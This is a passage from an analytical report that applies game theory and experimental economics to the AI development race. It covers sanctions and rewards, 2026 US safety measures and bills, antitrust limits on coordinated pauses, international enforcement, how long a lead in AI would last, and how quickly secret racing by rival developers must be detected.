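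But the sanctioners do not stay in control. Once the reckless teams have gone, careful teams that never sanction anyone do just as well as those that do. If these non-sanctioning teams become common, reckless teams return. A standing authority could avoid this problem because it would not have to win the race to survive.

Sanctions that hurt the target a lot and the sanctioner little can also suppress fast development when the risk is below 33%, even though both teams would be better off going fast. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. Rewards for careful rivals, such as sharing staff or knowledge, did not cause it in their model. If a reward speeds up a careful rival by 3 and slows the giver by 1.5, teams that give rewards can displace reckless ones at any risk above 44%. Careful teams that accept rewards but give none then displace the givers, but recklessness becomes less common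 in the process. Sanctions still worked at least as well as rewards in most of the range where teams were too reckless, so Han and colleagues favour rewards when the risk is unknown and sanctions when it is clearly high.

A government could also reward developers that hold back. In the running example, paying each of them 0.7 has the same effect on developers' choices as fining every racer 0.7. But the government has to pay every developer that complies, while a fine that deters everyone costs only the monitoring. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) offers another way to avoid suppressing useful work. If penalties applied only to developers that had promised to be careful, a developer that judged its work low-risk could decline to promise.

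The model's idea of over-regulation is narrow because a disaster in the model harms only the reckless team. If it also harmed the public, speed would be worthwhile over a smaller range of risks. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, also object that the model replaces strategic choice with a kind of natural selection that weeds out unsafe developers. Natural selection is a poor description of a few companies that may race only once.

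Han and colleagues found that their conclusions did not change when reckless teams risked detection in each round and lost that round's income if caught. In a short race for a very large prize, a penalty such as a fine has to affect a team's chance of winning to deter recklessness.

### American rules and proposals in 2026

Several American measures and proposals would involve outsiders in AI companies' decisions, but those that companies have signed or states have enacted do not limit the pace of AI development.

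| Measure | Who monitors | Penalty | Does it limit pace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee letter, July | Nobody | None | No, but it seeks the means to do so |
| Amodei's three-step plan, September | Outside evaluators inside each company | None specified | Its second step would, with government support |
| White House accord, September | Each company's safety team, hired auditor and board | None | No |
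| Amodei's proposals for legislation, November | Government agencies, licensed testers and evaluators inside companies | Government could block training or release | Yes |
| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | State officials, plus independent auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Fines | No, they mainly require disclosure |

The first step in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) is to give outside evaluators access like that of employees, which he committed Anthropic to doing. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access. The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and the third is coordination with authoritarian governments.

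President Trump and six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee.

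The auditors have no deadline. Each company also hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to keep its client happy. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution raised a similar concern about independent auditors before the accord, saying that until companies settle and publish their safety measures, such auditing would be "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" (Huamani and Chan, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). The accord could become stricter, since the White House is considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

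The state laws do have penalties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows only 72 hours for such reports, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster wrote in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers.

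California's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own published framework. This gives some legal force to the voluntary promises in the previous section. A company that had promised to delay a model until its safeguards were ready could face a fine for going ahead. But the company writes the framework, so it can avoid the fine by promising less.

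### What a lead is worth

A $1 million fine is very small for a leading AI company. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year, or more than $1 million an hour. A lead over competitors is worth far more than the fine. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling the delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

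If a company's revenue kept growing tenfold a year, as Anthropic's had for two years, a six-week delay would reduce its revenue on any given date by about 23%. If its annual revenue would otherwise be $10 billion, it would lose $2.3 billion a year.

The running example gives an even larger figure. Suppose the prize of 4 stands for a company worth $1 trillion. The gain of 0.7 from racing is then $175 billion, and the fine would have to be $500 billion if the chance of detection were 35%. The comparison is rough because a company's market value is not the same as the value of winning a race. It would also be unfair to judge the state laws by this standard alone. A company saves little by failing to publish a report, so a modest fine may be enough to make it comply, but not to make it slow down.

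The power to block a model is a much stronger threat. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The draft would let courts halt AI models for 45 days, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026). That is slightly longer than the delay Amodei called very substantial. But courts could halt only models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, as TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports. A regulator might find it hard to prove that a model posed such a threat before anyone had used it.

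Amodei's November proposals go further and would let the government block a model's release, training, or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates how much time these delays would gain. The estimates are medians from a model by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, and they have wide uncertainty.

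| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Anthropic's voluntary 14-day waiting period, if kept throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Under the same model, Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continued in the meantime, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. A delay can therefore hurt a company badly and do little for safety. A regulator that wants to slow dangerous AI needs to restrict the activities that bring it closer, which may not be the ones that matter most to customers.

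### Protection for incumbents

Rules that slow AI development could also protect the companies that are already ahead. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, told Amodei that a few powerful companies from one country would set the standards and the speed limit for everyone. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* points to Amodei's financial stake in the regulation he recommends.

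One response is to exempt smaller companies. New York's law and Anthropic's draft bill both use $500 million in annual revenue as a threshold. According to an essay in Lawfare, startups dispute that such exemptions spare them the cost of compliance. The exemption also creates a gap in enforcement, since a well-funded startup could build a very capable system before it had much revenue.

Keeping competitors out would probably raise prices and concentrate power, but it might not make the race more dangerous. In the models by Armstrong et al. and Bueno de Mesquita et al., having fewer competitors reduces the pressure to cut corners. A rule could therefore benefit incumbents and still make the public safer.

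Incumbents might also use their influence to obtain weak rules. The journalist Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the leaked draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress. Hashim thinks the draft might even have made it harder than under current law to stop the release of a dangerous model, and could have prevented stronger regulation later. Amodei took a firmer line in his November essay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes his view that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Amodei also wrote that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with the regulations.

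These criticisms are mostly about who writes the rules and how strict the rules are, and do not show that companies could restrain themselves without rules.

### Antitrust law

Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement against its harms, but they condemn some kinds without considering the reasons for them. Agreements to limit output are a standard example. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause could count as an agreement to limit output.

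The legal risk depends on how the pause works. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but its rivals have little reason to follow. A formal pact carries the greatest risk. A middle option, in which each company signs a contract with the same auditor and the auditor triggers the pauses, is easier to defend. It may still look like a pact, because one company's failed test would stop work at another.

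Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause effective, such as binding commitments, verification and consequences for cheating, would also help prove an illegal agreement. Safety may not be an adequate defence. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from an association of engineers, which had claimed that competitive bidding would endanger the public. A company might eventually win in court, but the prospect of years of litigation and triple damages could discourage it from agreeing to a pause.

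Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. That is true of steps a company takes alone, and perhaps of some forms of cooperation, but Amodei acknowledged that some of the most useful forms of cooperation were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Felstead favors a statute that requires developers to stop when their models reach specified capabilities. Most of the antitrust problem would then disappear, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy. Felstead thinks Congress is unlikely to pass such a statute soon and suggests clearer guidance from the antitrust agencies in the meantime. Antitrust law strengthens the case for an outside enforcer because it makes private agreements risky for the companies, which leaves public rules as the safer route.

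### A government that wants to win

A regulator can sustain restraint only if it wants restraint. The full title of the US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) begins with "Winning the Race". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that when the White House announced the accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Federal legislation has largely stalled, though *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that this could change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January.

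The government also has economic reasons to avoid a slowdown. Axios reported in July that roughly 40% of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI. A large enough penalty could hurt many voters' savings, so companies might doubt that the government would impose it.

Foreign competition makes this problem worse. In the running example, suppose an American company faces a foreign rival that is racing, and the American government fines its own company 0.8 for racing too. The company would get 0.2 by racing and 0.6 by holding back, so it holds back. But the fine only moves money from the company to the government, so the country as a whole would still get 1.0 if the company raced and 0.6 if it held back. A government that cared only about this comparison would not impose the fine.

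Supporters of domestic limits reply that the United States is far enough ahead to slow down somewhat. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei takes this position and sees other ways to restrain China. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." If the American lead is secure, moderate limits may do the country little harm. Lifland agrees that the government should have the power to block dangerous models, but thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. If so, domestic enforcement would provide some time, but the two countries would probably still need an agreement.

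### What an international agency could do

No authority can fine the United States or China as a government can fine a company, so states cannot count on anyone to enforce a bargain, even one that would benefit both. Stafford and Trager illustrate this with a leader that offers to pay a laggard to stay out of a race. If the leader pays in full up front, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. If it pays in instalments, the leader will stop paying once it is too far ahead for the laggard to catch up. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the deal. Two companies in the same country could instead sign a contract and ask a court to enforce it.

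Stafford and Trager propose instead that the leader share some of its technology in return for the laggard giving up the most dangerous kind of research. Sharing keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its word, so each side has a continuing reason to comply. They find that this bargain can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly. But when the prize for winning and the benefits of ordinary AI advances are both large, the leader has no reason to make a deal unless the laggard is already fairly close.

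Stafford and Trager's model for this is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency provides technical help and inspects facilities. Stafford and Trager note that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have done so, and they think civilian assistance helped persuade countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to forgo them. Protection by nuclear-armed allies also played a part. Some critics believe the assistance helped spread weapons technology.

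An agency for AI could likewise set common standards, inspect facilities and distribute the benefits of safe technology to countries that complied. Amodei has suggested that a global standards body might test models for dangerous capabilities before release. A later section examines what inspectors could observe.

Better inspection would reduce the penalty that states needed to threaten. If an agency raised the chance of detection from 35% to 70%, the necessary penalty in the running example would fall from 2.0 to 1.0. But the agency could not impose even that smaller penalty on a powerful state by itself. Its members would have to impose it, for example through sanctions or by resuming the race.

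The IAEA has the same limitation. If it finds that a state has broken its commitments, it can report the state to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The United States and China are both permanent members of the Council, and either can veto a resolution against itself.

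## Does the contest repeat often enough for retaliation to matter?

If no court or agency can punish a powerful state for breaking an agreement, the state mainly has to fear retaliation by its rivals. That threat deters it only if it still has something to lose. In a trade war it usually does, because the other side can raise its own tariffs the next year. But if a few months of secret racing could secure a lasting lead in AI, retaliation would come too late, and the contest would be much like a single round.

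### Adding a decisive lead to the grim trigger

Let w be the chance that one round of lone racing secures a permanent lead, worth T in every later round. If the attempt fails, the rival's grim trigger takes effect and the cheater receives R from then on. A developer that cheats can therefore expect a total of

T + δ[wT + (1 − w)R]/(1 − δ).

Permanent restraint is still worth C/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good as cheating when

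δ(1 − w) ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

The right-hand side is unchanged, at 0.32 with the payoffs used so far. On the left, δ is now multiplied by 1 − w, because retaliation hurts the cheater only if there is a next round and the cheater has not already won. If w exceeds 0.68, restraint cannot be sustained, however patient the developers are.

Even this limit may be too high. A developer with a secure lead could slow down and still keep the prize. Gan's formula would then use a 10% risk of catastrophe instead of 20% and deduct 0.2 instead of 0.8, which makes each later round worth 4.3 instead of 3.2. The table shows the highest w at which the grim trigger still works in each case.

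| Discount factor (δ) | Highest w if the winner keeps racing | Highest w if the winner can slow down |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36% | 24% |
| 0.7 | 55% | 36% |
| 0.9 | 65% | 43% |
| Close to 1 | 68% | 45% |

A government can change this calculation for companies in its jurisdiction. Suppose w is 80%, but the government has an even chance of breaking up the winner's lead and returning the winner to a race with its rivals. The chance of a lasting lead is then only 40%, and a δ of 0.53 is enough for restraint if the winner keeps racing. Nobody could do the same to a state that had gained a lasting military lead.

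### Would a lead last?

Advocates of racing tend to think w is high. *Against racing to AGI*, which starts from many of their premises but argues that racing is in nobody's interest, traces their view to the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to let its owner dominate the world. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote that if AI improved very rapidly, "a lead of mere months could be decisive," because it could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. It also quotes a prediction that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. This has not happened so far, and by Amodei's account the leading American companies are still only months apart.

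In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first would be enough to give a developer a decisive advantage. They imagine AI capability rising through numbered levels. A developer at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. If progress is fairly continuous, such an advantage requires a large lead, and they see several obstacles to getting one.

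Extra computing power and data may bring diminishing returns, which would make catching up easier than advancing the frontier. Followers can also train their systems on the outputs of a leader's model, and states can steal the model. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level scale of security, where the top level can withstand the best-resourced state attackers. A state that expected to fall permanently behind might also sabotage the leader's data centres. Even a superior AI system would not immediately produce the drones and other weapons on which military strength depends.

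Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4 for racing against a restrained rival (T), 3 for mutual restraint (C), 2 for mutual racing (R) and 0 for restraint against a racing rival (S). They lower R to 1 to reflect the dangers of a race, and then lower T to 3 because they think a decisive lead is less likely than advocates of racing suppose. T now equals C, so racing no longer beats restraint against a restrained rival. This result depends on an exact tie, and they say that only the order of the numbers matters. But repetition could help even if their argument only partly succeeds. If T stayed at 4, lowering R to 1 would still reduce the grim-trigger threshold from 0.5 to 0.33, as long as a single breach could not win the contest.

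They admit that none of these considerations is conclusive. AI might help companies secure their models against theft, for example. The historical argument about weapons production is also weaker if AI could design new weapons or disable an opponent's defences before a battle began. Continuous progress makes a decisive lead harder to obtain but doesn't limit how large a lead can become.

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) asks when an early lead in AGI would grow and when it would fade. The model tracks the gaps between two economies in technology, use of AI and computing hardware. Imitation and the spread of knowledge tend to close these gaps. But better AI can speed up AI research, wider use can provide experience that improves the technology, and the resulting income can pay for more hardware. If these effects are strong enough, even a modest lead keeps growing.

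The evidence is consistent with a lead that shrinks or one that grows. In Sytsma's simulations, the technology gap's feedback on itself ranges from −0.30 to 0.50 a year. Taken alone, the lower figure would halve the gap about every 2.3 years, and the higher would double it about every 1.4 years. Sytsma also finds that wider use and reinvestment alone can make a lead lasting, even without self-improving AI. In that case, a follower can delay or prevent the leader's dominance, especially if it acts while the gap is small. Retaliation could therefore still work, but not if the follower waited too long. The model leaves out alignment failures and loss of control, so it describes how long a lead would last if the leader's AI worked as intended.

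The dispute also matters because states act on what they believe about w. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), writing for RAND, argue that an all-out race would endanger American security if it were driven by the belief that the first mover would gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. A government that believed w was 80% would have reason to race even if the true figure were 10%.

### AI that speeds up AI research

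If AI systems do more of the AI research, a developer can make more progress before its rival notices and responds. For example, if automation makes software progress four times as fast, a secret head start of six weeks is worth 24 weeks of progress at the old pace. This raises w. The contest may also finish sooner, which lowers δ.

If δ is 0.9 and w is 10%, δ(1 − w) is 0.81, far above the 0.32 needed to sustain restraint. If automation lowered δ to 0.6 and raised w to 50%, the product would be 0.30, and the grim trigger would no longer sustain restraint. Anthropic's November announcement about its threshold for automated research suggests that such a change is no longer a remote possibility.

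Sytsma's upper figure of 0.50 comes from a rough calculation of this effect. It starts from an estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year. Research automation makes this four times as fast, which adds three times the original rate. Sytsma assumes that half of this progress affects the overall quality of the technology and that a quarter of the gain stays with the leader after others imitate it. That gives 1.4 × 3 × 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.5. If the leader kept only a tenth of the gain, the result would be about 0.2.

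Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that very rapid progress would also make the leading system harder to control. A state that lost control of its AI would have no strategic advantage. This is a good reason not to want such a race, but it lowers w only for a government that takes the risk seriously, because a government confident of keeping control would still see a chance to win.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the contest as a repeated game between two countries. In every round, there is a fixed chance that one of them develops AGI, which ends the game. Until then, both earn income from ordinary AI. The grim trigger can sustain restraint if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and if being first is not worth too much more than being second.

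A numerical example shows how these conditions interact. Suppose that being first is worth 10 more than being second, and that racing alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 80%. If either country is racing when AGI arrives, both lose 2. In each round before AGI arrives, a country earns 1.0 under mutual restraint, 0.8 under mutual racing and 1.2 by racing alone. The grim trigger then sustains restraint as long as the chance of AGI arriving in each round is below about 66%. If being first were worth 40 more than being second, that threshold would fall to about 20%.

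The example assumes that, until the finish, the countries earn more from mutual restraint than from mutual racing. This could be wrong, since customers pay for better models. If mutual racing earned more, a more distant finish would make restraint harder to sustain, because each country would give up income for longer.

Abraham and colleagues keep the chance of AGI the same in every round, but they note that it could rise as knowledge accumulates. A foreseeable rise would bring back the problem of backward induction. If δ is 0.9 and both sides expect w to start at 10% and rise by ten percentage points a year, w will be at least 70% from the seventh year on. No threat can sustain restraint at that level, so cooperation would unravel back to the first year. The argument is weaker if neither side knows when a decisive lead will become possible, which is a realistic assumption about AI.

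### Reducing the gain from cheating first

The parties to an agreement can also try to lower w themselves. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that an agreement is more stable when the first party to break it gains little. In their model, two states keep an agreement worth 1 to each. If one cheats, the other responds by racing as soon as it finds out, and one of them eventually wins unless the race ends in catastrophe. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. Cheating is unprofitable when

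(value of winning) × (chance of no catastrophe) × (chance that the first cheater wins) < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suppose that winning is worth 1.5 and that the race has a 10% chance of catastrophe. The agreement is then stable unless the first cheater has at least a 74% chance of winning. If detection is very fast, the cheater's chance should be close to 50%, well below that threshold.

The margin depends heavily on how much states want to win. If winning is worth 2, a 56% chance is enough to make cheating worthwhile. If it is worth 3, even an even chance is enough, and faster detection alone cannot save the agreement. More danger has the opposite effect. When winning is worth 1.5, a one-third risk of catastrophe makes cheating unprofitable even for a state that would otherwise be certain to win. (Aarne and Petrie give a different formula for this limit, but one-third is what their inequality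 implies.)

A state would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe, and allowing for this makes cheating more tempting. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the 74% threshold would fall to about 68%.

Based on their model, Aarne and Petrie expect an agreement in which states only verify each other's conduct to be more stable, in most cases, than one in which AI chips automatically refuse to run forbidden work. If the chips enforced the agreement, a state that secretly found a way around their restrictions could race while its rivals were still held back, and the rivals might need time to remove the restrictions. With verification alone, they could respond immediately. Aarne and Petrie make an exception if racing for a very short time, perhaps hours, could be decisive, but they do not find that plausible at present.

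Verification also has a drawback. States that kept large amounts of unrestricted computing power could start a very fast race if the agreement collapsed. In the model, the danger of such a race helps deter cheating, but it would also make a mistaken accusation much more harmful.

Fast verification lets rivals respond sooner to cheating, but the gap between a company's public and internal models delays their response. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, includes a version of its theoretical model in which new capabilities become visible only after a delay. In that version, a longer delay lets a cheating firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond. Showing internal models to rivals or inspectors earlier would reduce what a firm could gain by cheating.

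A state can also act without an agreement to reduce a rival's potential gain. Frelinger and Mueller propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. If the United States could survive a period of being behind, a rival's lead would be less likely to become permanent.

### What happens when people play repeated games

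Laboratory experiments can test whether people respond to the prospect of future rounds as the theory predicts. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) separated the effect of an uncertain ending from that of a longer game. In the experiment, 390 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, played prisoner's dilemmas anonymously over computers and earned about $19 each. In half of the sessions, a die roll after each round decided whether the game continued. In the other half, players knew the number of rounds in advance, which Dal Bó matched to the average length of the games with random endings.

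After players had completed a few games, they cooperated 9% of the time in single-round games and 38% of the time in games with a 75% chance of another round after each one. Games with a 75% chance of continuing last four rounds on average. In the first round of these games, 46% of players cooperated, compared with 35% in games of exactly four rounds. In the fourth round, 35% cooperated when the game might continue and 11% when it was certain to end. The players were therefore responding to the prospect of further play as well as to the length of the game.

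Dal Bó also tested the threshold for δ, using two sets of payoffs and a 50% chance of another round. The grim-trigger threshold was 0.54 for the first set, which ruled out steady cooperation in theory, and 0.45 for the second, which allowed it. Both players cooperated in 3% of rounds under the first set and 19% under the second. Cooperation was more common where the theory allowed it, as the formula predicted, but most pairs still did not achieve it.

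Dal Bó and Fréchette studied why in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011). They had 266 undergraduates at New York University play 23 to 77 repeated games each, and the students earned about $26 on average. T was 50, R was 25 and S was 12, while C varied. The table shows how often players cooperated in the first round of a game. It also shows how confident a player would have to be that the other was using a grim trigger, rather than always defecting, for the grim trigger to be the better choice.

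| | C = 32 | C = 40 | C = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim-trigger threshold for δ | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Cooperation when δ = 0.5 | 10% | 19% | 39% |
| Confidence needed when δ = 0.5 | no level is enough | 72% | 38% |
| Cooperation when δ = 0.75 | 26% | 61% | 85% |
| Confidence needed when δ = 0.75 | 81% | 27% | 16% |

Cooperation was common only when it required little confidence in the other player, and the differences grew with experience. Where the theory ruled out cooperation, the rate fell from 29% early in the sessions to about 6% much later. Where the theory allowed cooperation but it required more than 50% confidence, the rate fell from 31% to 22%. Where it required less confidence, the rate rose from 47% to 71%, though it still declined in some of those sessions.

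This suggests that a decisive lead could undermine restraint well before w reaches the limits calculated above. The next table applies the same test to the running payoffs, assuming that once a developer's rival secures a permanent lead, the developer receives S in every later round.

| Chance that lone racing is decisive (w) | Confidence needed when δ = 0.5 | Confidence needed when δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
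| 0% | 33% | 3% |
| 20% | 57% | 11% |
| 30% | 79% | 18% |
| 50% | no level is enough | 43% |
| 60% | no level is enough | 74% |

With a δ of 0.5 and a w of 20%, the grim trigger can still sustain restraint in theory, but each developer would have to be at least 57% sure that the other would cooperate. In the experiment, cooperation was at most 39% wherever players had to be more than about a third sure of this. Patient developers could tolerate a much higher w.

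### Games with a known end

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, combined data on 340 people from five earlier experiments with a known last round and ran a new experiment. They found that players gradually learn to cooperate with a cooperative partner until some round near the end and then defect. With experience, players defect earlier, as backward induction predicts, but this shift can be very slow. In games of eight or ten rounds, cooperation in the first round rose with experience. Their simulations suggest that some cooperation could persist even among very experienced players when the payoffs favour it.

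They also found that longer games produced more cooperation largely because players had more to gain from cooperating. When they changed the number of rounds but kept the value of cooperating the same, first-round cooperation hardly changed.

These findings are only partly reassuring for AI. Developers might cooperate for some time even if they expected the contest to end on a known date. But cooperation in the experiments broke down near the end, and an AI race would probably be most dangerous near its end. A last-minute defection there reduced the other player's payoff for one round, but in an AI race it could decide the whole contest.

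### From students to companies and states

In Dal Bó's experiment, a player with a defecting partner gained 12.5 cents a round by defecting too. The students' cooperation rates are a poor guide to those of a trillion-dollar company or a nuclear-armed state, because larger stakes could make either more careful or more ruthless. As in Axelrod's tournaments, the players saw exactly what their partners had done and could not eliminate one another. Executives and diplomats, unlike Dal Bó's anonymous students, can negotiate and build reputations, which might make cooperation easier.

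The experiments are better evidence about which conditions affect cooperation than about how often developers would cooperate. The effect of future rounds holds across different groups of students and different payoffs. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) combined 15 studies with 2,415 participants and more than 157,000 choices, and found that cooperation rose with δ and fell when players had more to gain by defecting or more to lose by cooperating with a defector.

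In their survey, they also estimated how much first-round cooperation would rise, with one set of payoffs, if the chance of another round went from about 10% to about 90%. The increase was only about 14 percentage points among people playing their first repeated game, but it reached 39 points by the seventh game and 61 by the fifteenth. This is worrying for AI because companies and governments, though experienced in other rivalries, will probably go through the race to AGI only once. They may respond to the chance of future rounds less consistently than practised laboratory players do.

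Newer experiments come closer to an AI race by adding a prize for finishing first. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two players choose each round between safe development, which moves them forward by 1, and unsafe development, which moves them forward by 1.5 but raises their own risk of losing everything. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who is ahead wins 100, and a tie splits the prize. If one player always chooses unsafe development and the other starts safely and then copies each move, the first player stays half a step ahead. Retaliation in kind never closes that gap, so the first player wins the whole prize unless they lose everything to the risk they took.

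*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates that two players who always develop safely in its game can expect a payoff of 59 each. Two who never do can expect 68 each before accounting for the risk of disaster, so they are worse off only if that risk exceeds about 13%. The experiment found that falling behind pushed players towards unsafe development, so a developer that is losing may start to race even if its rival has broken no agreement.

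## How quickly must cheating be detected?

In Dal Bó's experiment with students and Axelrod's tournaments between programs, a defection was visible as soon as the round ended. An AI developer might be able to hide its racing for much longer, and it would receive the temptation payoff, T, in every round until its rival noticed.

Suppose the rival discovers the racing after k rounds and then races forever. The cheater receives T for k rounds and R in every later round. Restraint is at least as good when

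δᵏ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

If k is 1, this is the grim-trigger condition used so far. The right-hand side is still 0.32 with the running payoffs. When δ is 0.9, δᵏ is 0.35 for k = 10 and 0.31 for k = 11, so the agreement can survive a delay of at most ten rounds.

Cheating must be detected sooner if each hidden round also gives the cheater a chance, w, of securing a permanent lead. The left-hand side then becomes (δ(1 − w))ᵏ. The table shows the longest delay, in rounds, at which the grim trigger still deters cheating.

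| δ | No chance of a permanent lead | 10% chance per hidden round | 30% chance per hidden round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 22 | 7 | 2 |

Patience helps a great deal when a secret racer can't win outright, and very little when it can.

The first column is probably too lenient. If a round is a year and δ is 0.9, the column implies that rivals could take ten years to notice a secret programme without undermining the agreement. The formula treats each hidden round as a separate gain, but a developer that raced for a year would build a lead and still have it when its rival found out.

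### Secret progress at companies

Fudenberg and Koh allow for such a lead in the version of their safety-threshold model with hidden progress. Each firm deploys a model after a fixed lag. Until then, the model earns nothing, endangers nobody and is invisible to the rival. Once the rival notices a breach, both firms race at the same speed, so the cheater keeps a lead of (1 − g) × lag for good. (In *Racing to Ruin*, the delay was in learning that a rival had stopped.)

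Their Proposition 4 compares the value of cheating with the value of restraint. If the hazard above the safety threshold is a constant h, cheating is worth

(1 − e^(−x × lag))/x + e^(−x × lag)/y

per unit of current profit, where x = r − α + βg + h and y = r − α + β + h. The first term is what the cheater earns before its rival notices, and the second is what it earns afterwards.

In the earlier worked example, α was 2, β was 1, r was 3 and g was 0.5. With a constant hazard of 0.9, x is 2.4 and y is 2.9. Cheating is then worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once, and its value approaches 0.417 as the rival takes longer to notice. Permanent restraint is worth 0.40. Cheating is worth the same if the rival takes about 0.61 time units to notice, so restraint survives only if the rival notices within that time.

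If racing raises a firm's profits at a rate of 50% a year, one time unit is four years and the limit is about 2.4 years. The table shows how the limit depends on the danger, with everything else unchanged.

| Annual hazard while racing above the threshold | Longest lag that restraint can survive |
|---|---|
| 12.5% or less | none |
| 15% | 4 months |
| 17.5% | 9 months |
| 20% | 17 months |
| 22.5% | 29 months |
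| 24% | 46 months |
| 25% or more | no limit |

If its rival never responded, a firm that raced instead of holding back would raise its profit growth by (1 − g)α, which is 25 percentage points a year here. The limit disappears at 25% because an annual hazard at least that large cancels the gain even if the racing is never detected. Neither firm then needs the threat of retaliation to hold back. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, because a firm that slows down alone does not make its rival's models any safer.

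The limit is very sensitive to the hazard when the hazard is between 12.5% and 25%. It also depends on how heavily firms discount future profits. These figures imply a discount rate of 75% a year. At a rate of 30%, the limit for a hazard of 22.5% would rise from 2.4 years to 7.7.

The assumption that a hidden model does nothing until its release is also doubtful. A company could use the model to build the next one, so the same lag would give it a larger lead. But the hidden model could also cause a disaster inside the company, which would make cheating less attractive.

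### A game with inspectors

Gan studies the problem for two countries and adds the cost of monitoring. The question is whether both would agree to pause their most advanced AI work and then keep to the pause. The game has the following steps:

1. The leading country proposes a level of monitoring, m. This is the average number of findings a month that inspectors would make if a country were cheating.
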